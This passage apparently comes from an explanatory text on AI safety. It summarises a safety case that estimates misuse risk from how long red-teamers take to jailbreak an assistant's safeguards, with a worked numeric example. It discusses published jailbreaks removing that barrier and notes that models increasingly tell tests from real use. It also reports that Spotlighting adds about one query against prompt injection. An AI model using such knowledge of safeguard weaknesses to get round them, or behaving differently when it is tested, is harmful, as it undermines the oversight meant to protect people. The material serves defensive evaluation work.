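Whether seven hours is enough depends on who wants to cause harm and how long they would persist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to relate the two. Three of its six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

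They start with a novice who wants to cause large-scale harm. Let p_pre(t) be the probability of success after working for time t with an unprotected assistant. If the novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes additional time E(r), which the red team measures. The protected assistant's curve is the same curve with this delay added:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

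Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from each success, and f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to invest. The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The assistant's contribution to risk is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

Suppose 20 people make a serious attempt each year. An attempt requires 300 requests, which take 30 days at ten a day, and anyone who completes them has a 10% chance of causing the harm. If half would persist for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 per year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only a tenth would persist for 90, the expected number falls to 0.2. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra 60 days to one, the expected number returns to nearly 1.

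The main weakness of effort as a measure is that once one person has spent 60 days finding a jailbreak and published it, everyone else can use it without doing that work. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them where necessary. The developer has to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. In one simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit after the safeguards suddenly stopped working, so responding within a month was fast enough.

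They also guard against overfitting. The developer doesn't train on the red team's queries, except through the routine patches that any discovered jailbreak would receive. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for and earn large rewards for success. When a prompt is found by search, the attacker used to measure effort should be different from the one used to shape the prompt.

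Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate how many people would try and how long they would persist, and the result can depend heavily on those guesses. The method also assumes that the LLM behaves the same way in tests as in use. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

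For many safety prompts, the method would give discouraging results. It suits harms that take weeks of work and hundreds of requests, whereas an injection that leaks a password has to succeed only once. A safety prompt can also add very little work for the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding Spotlighting raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack by one.
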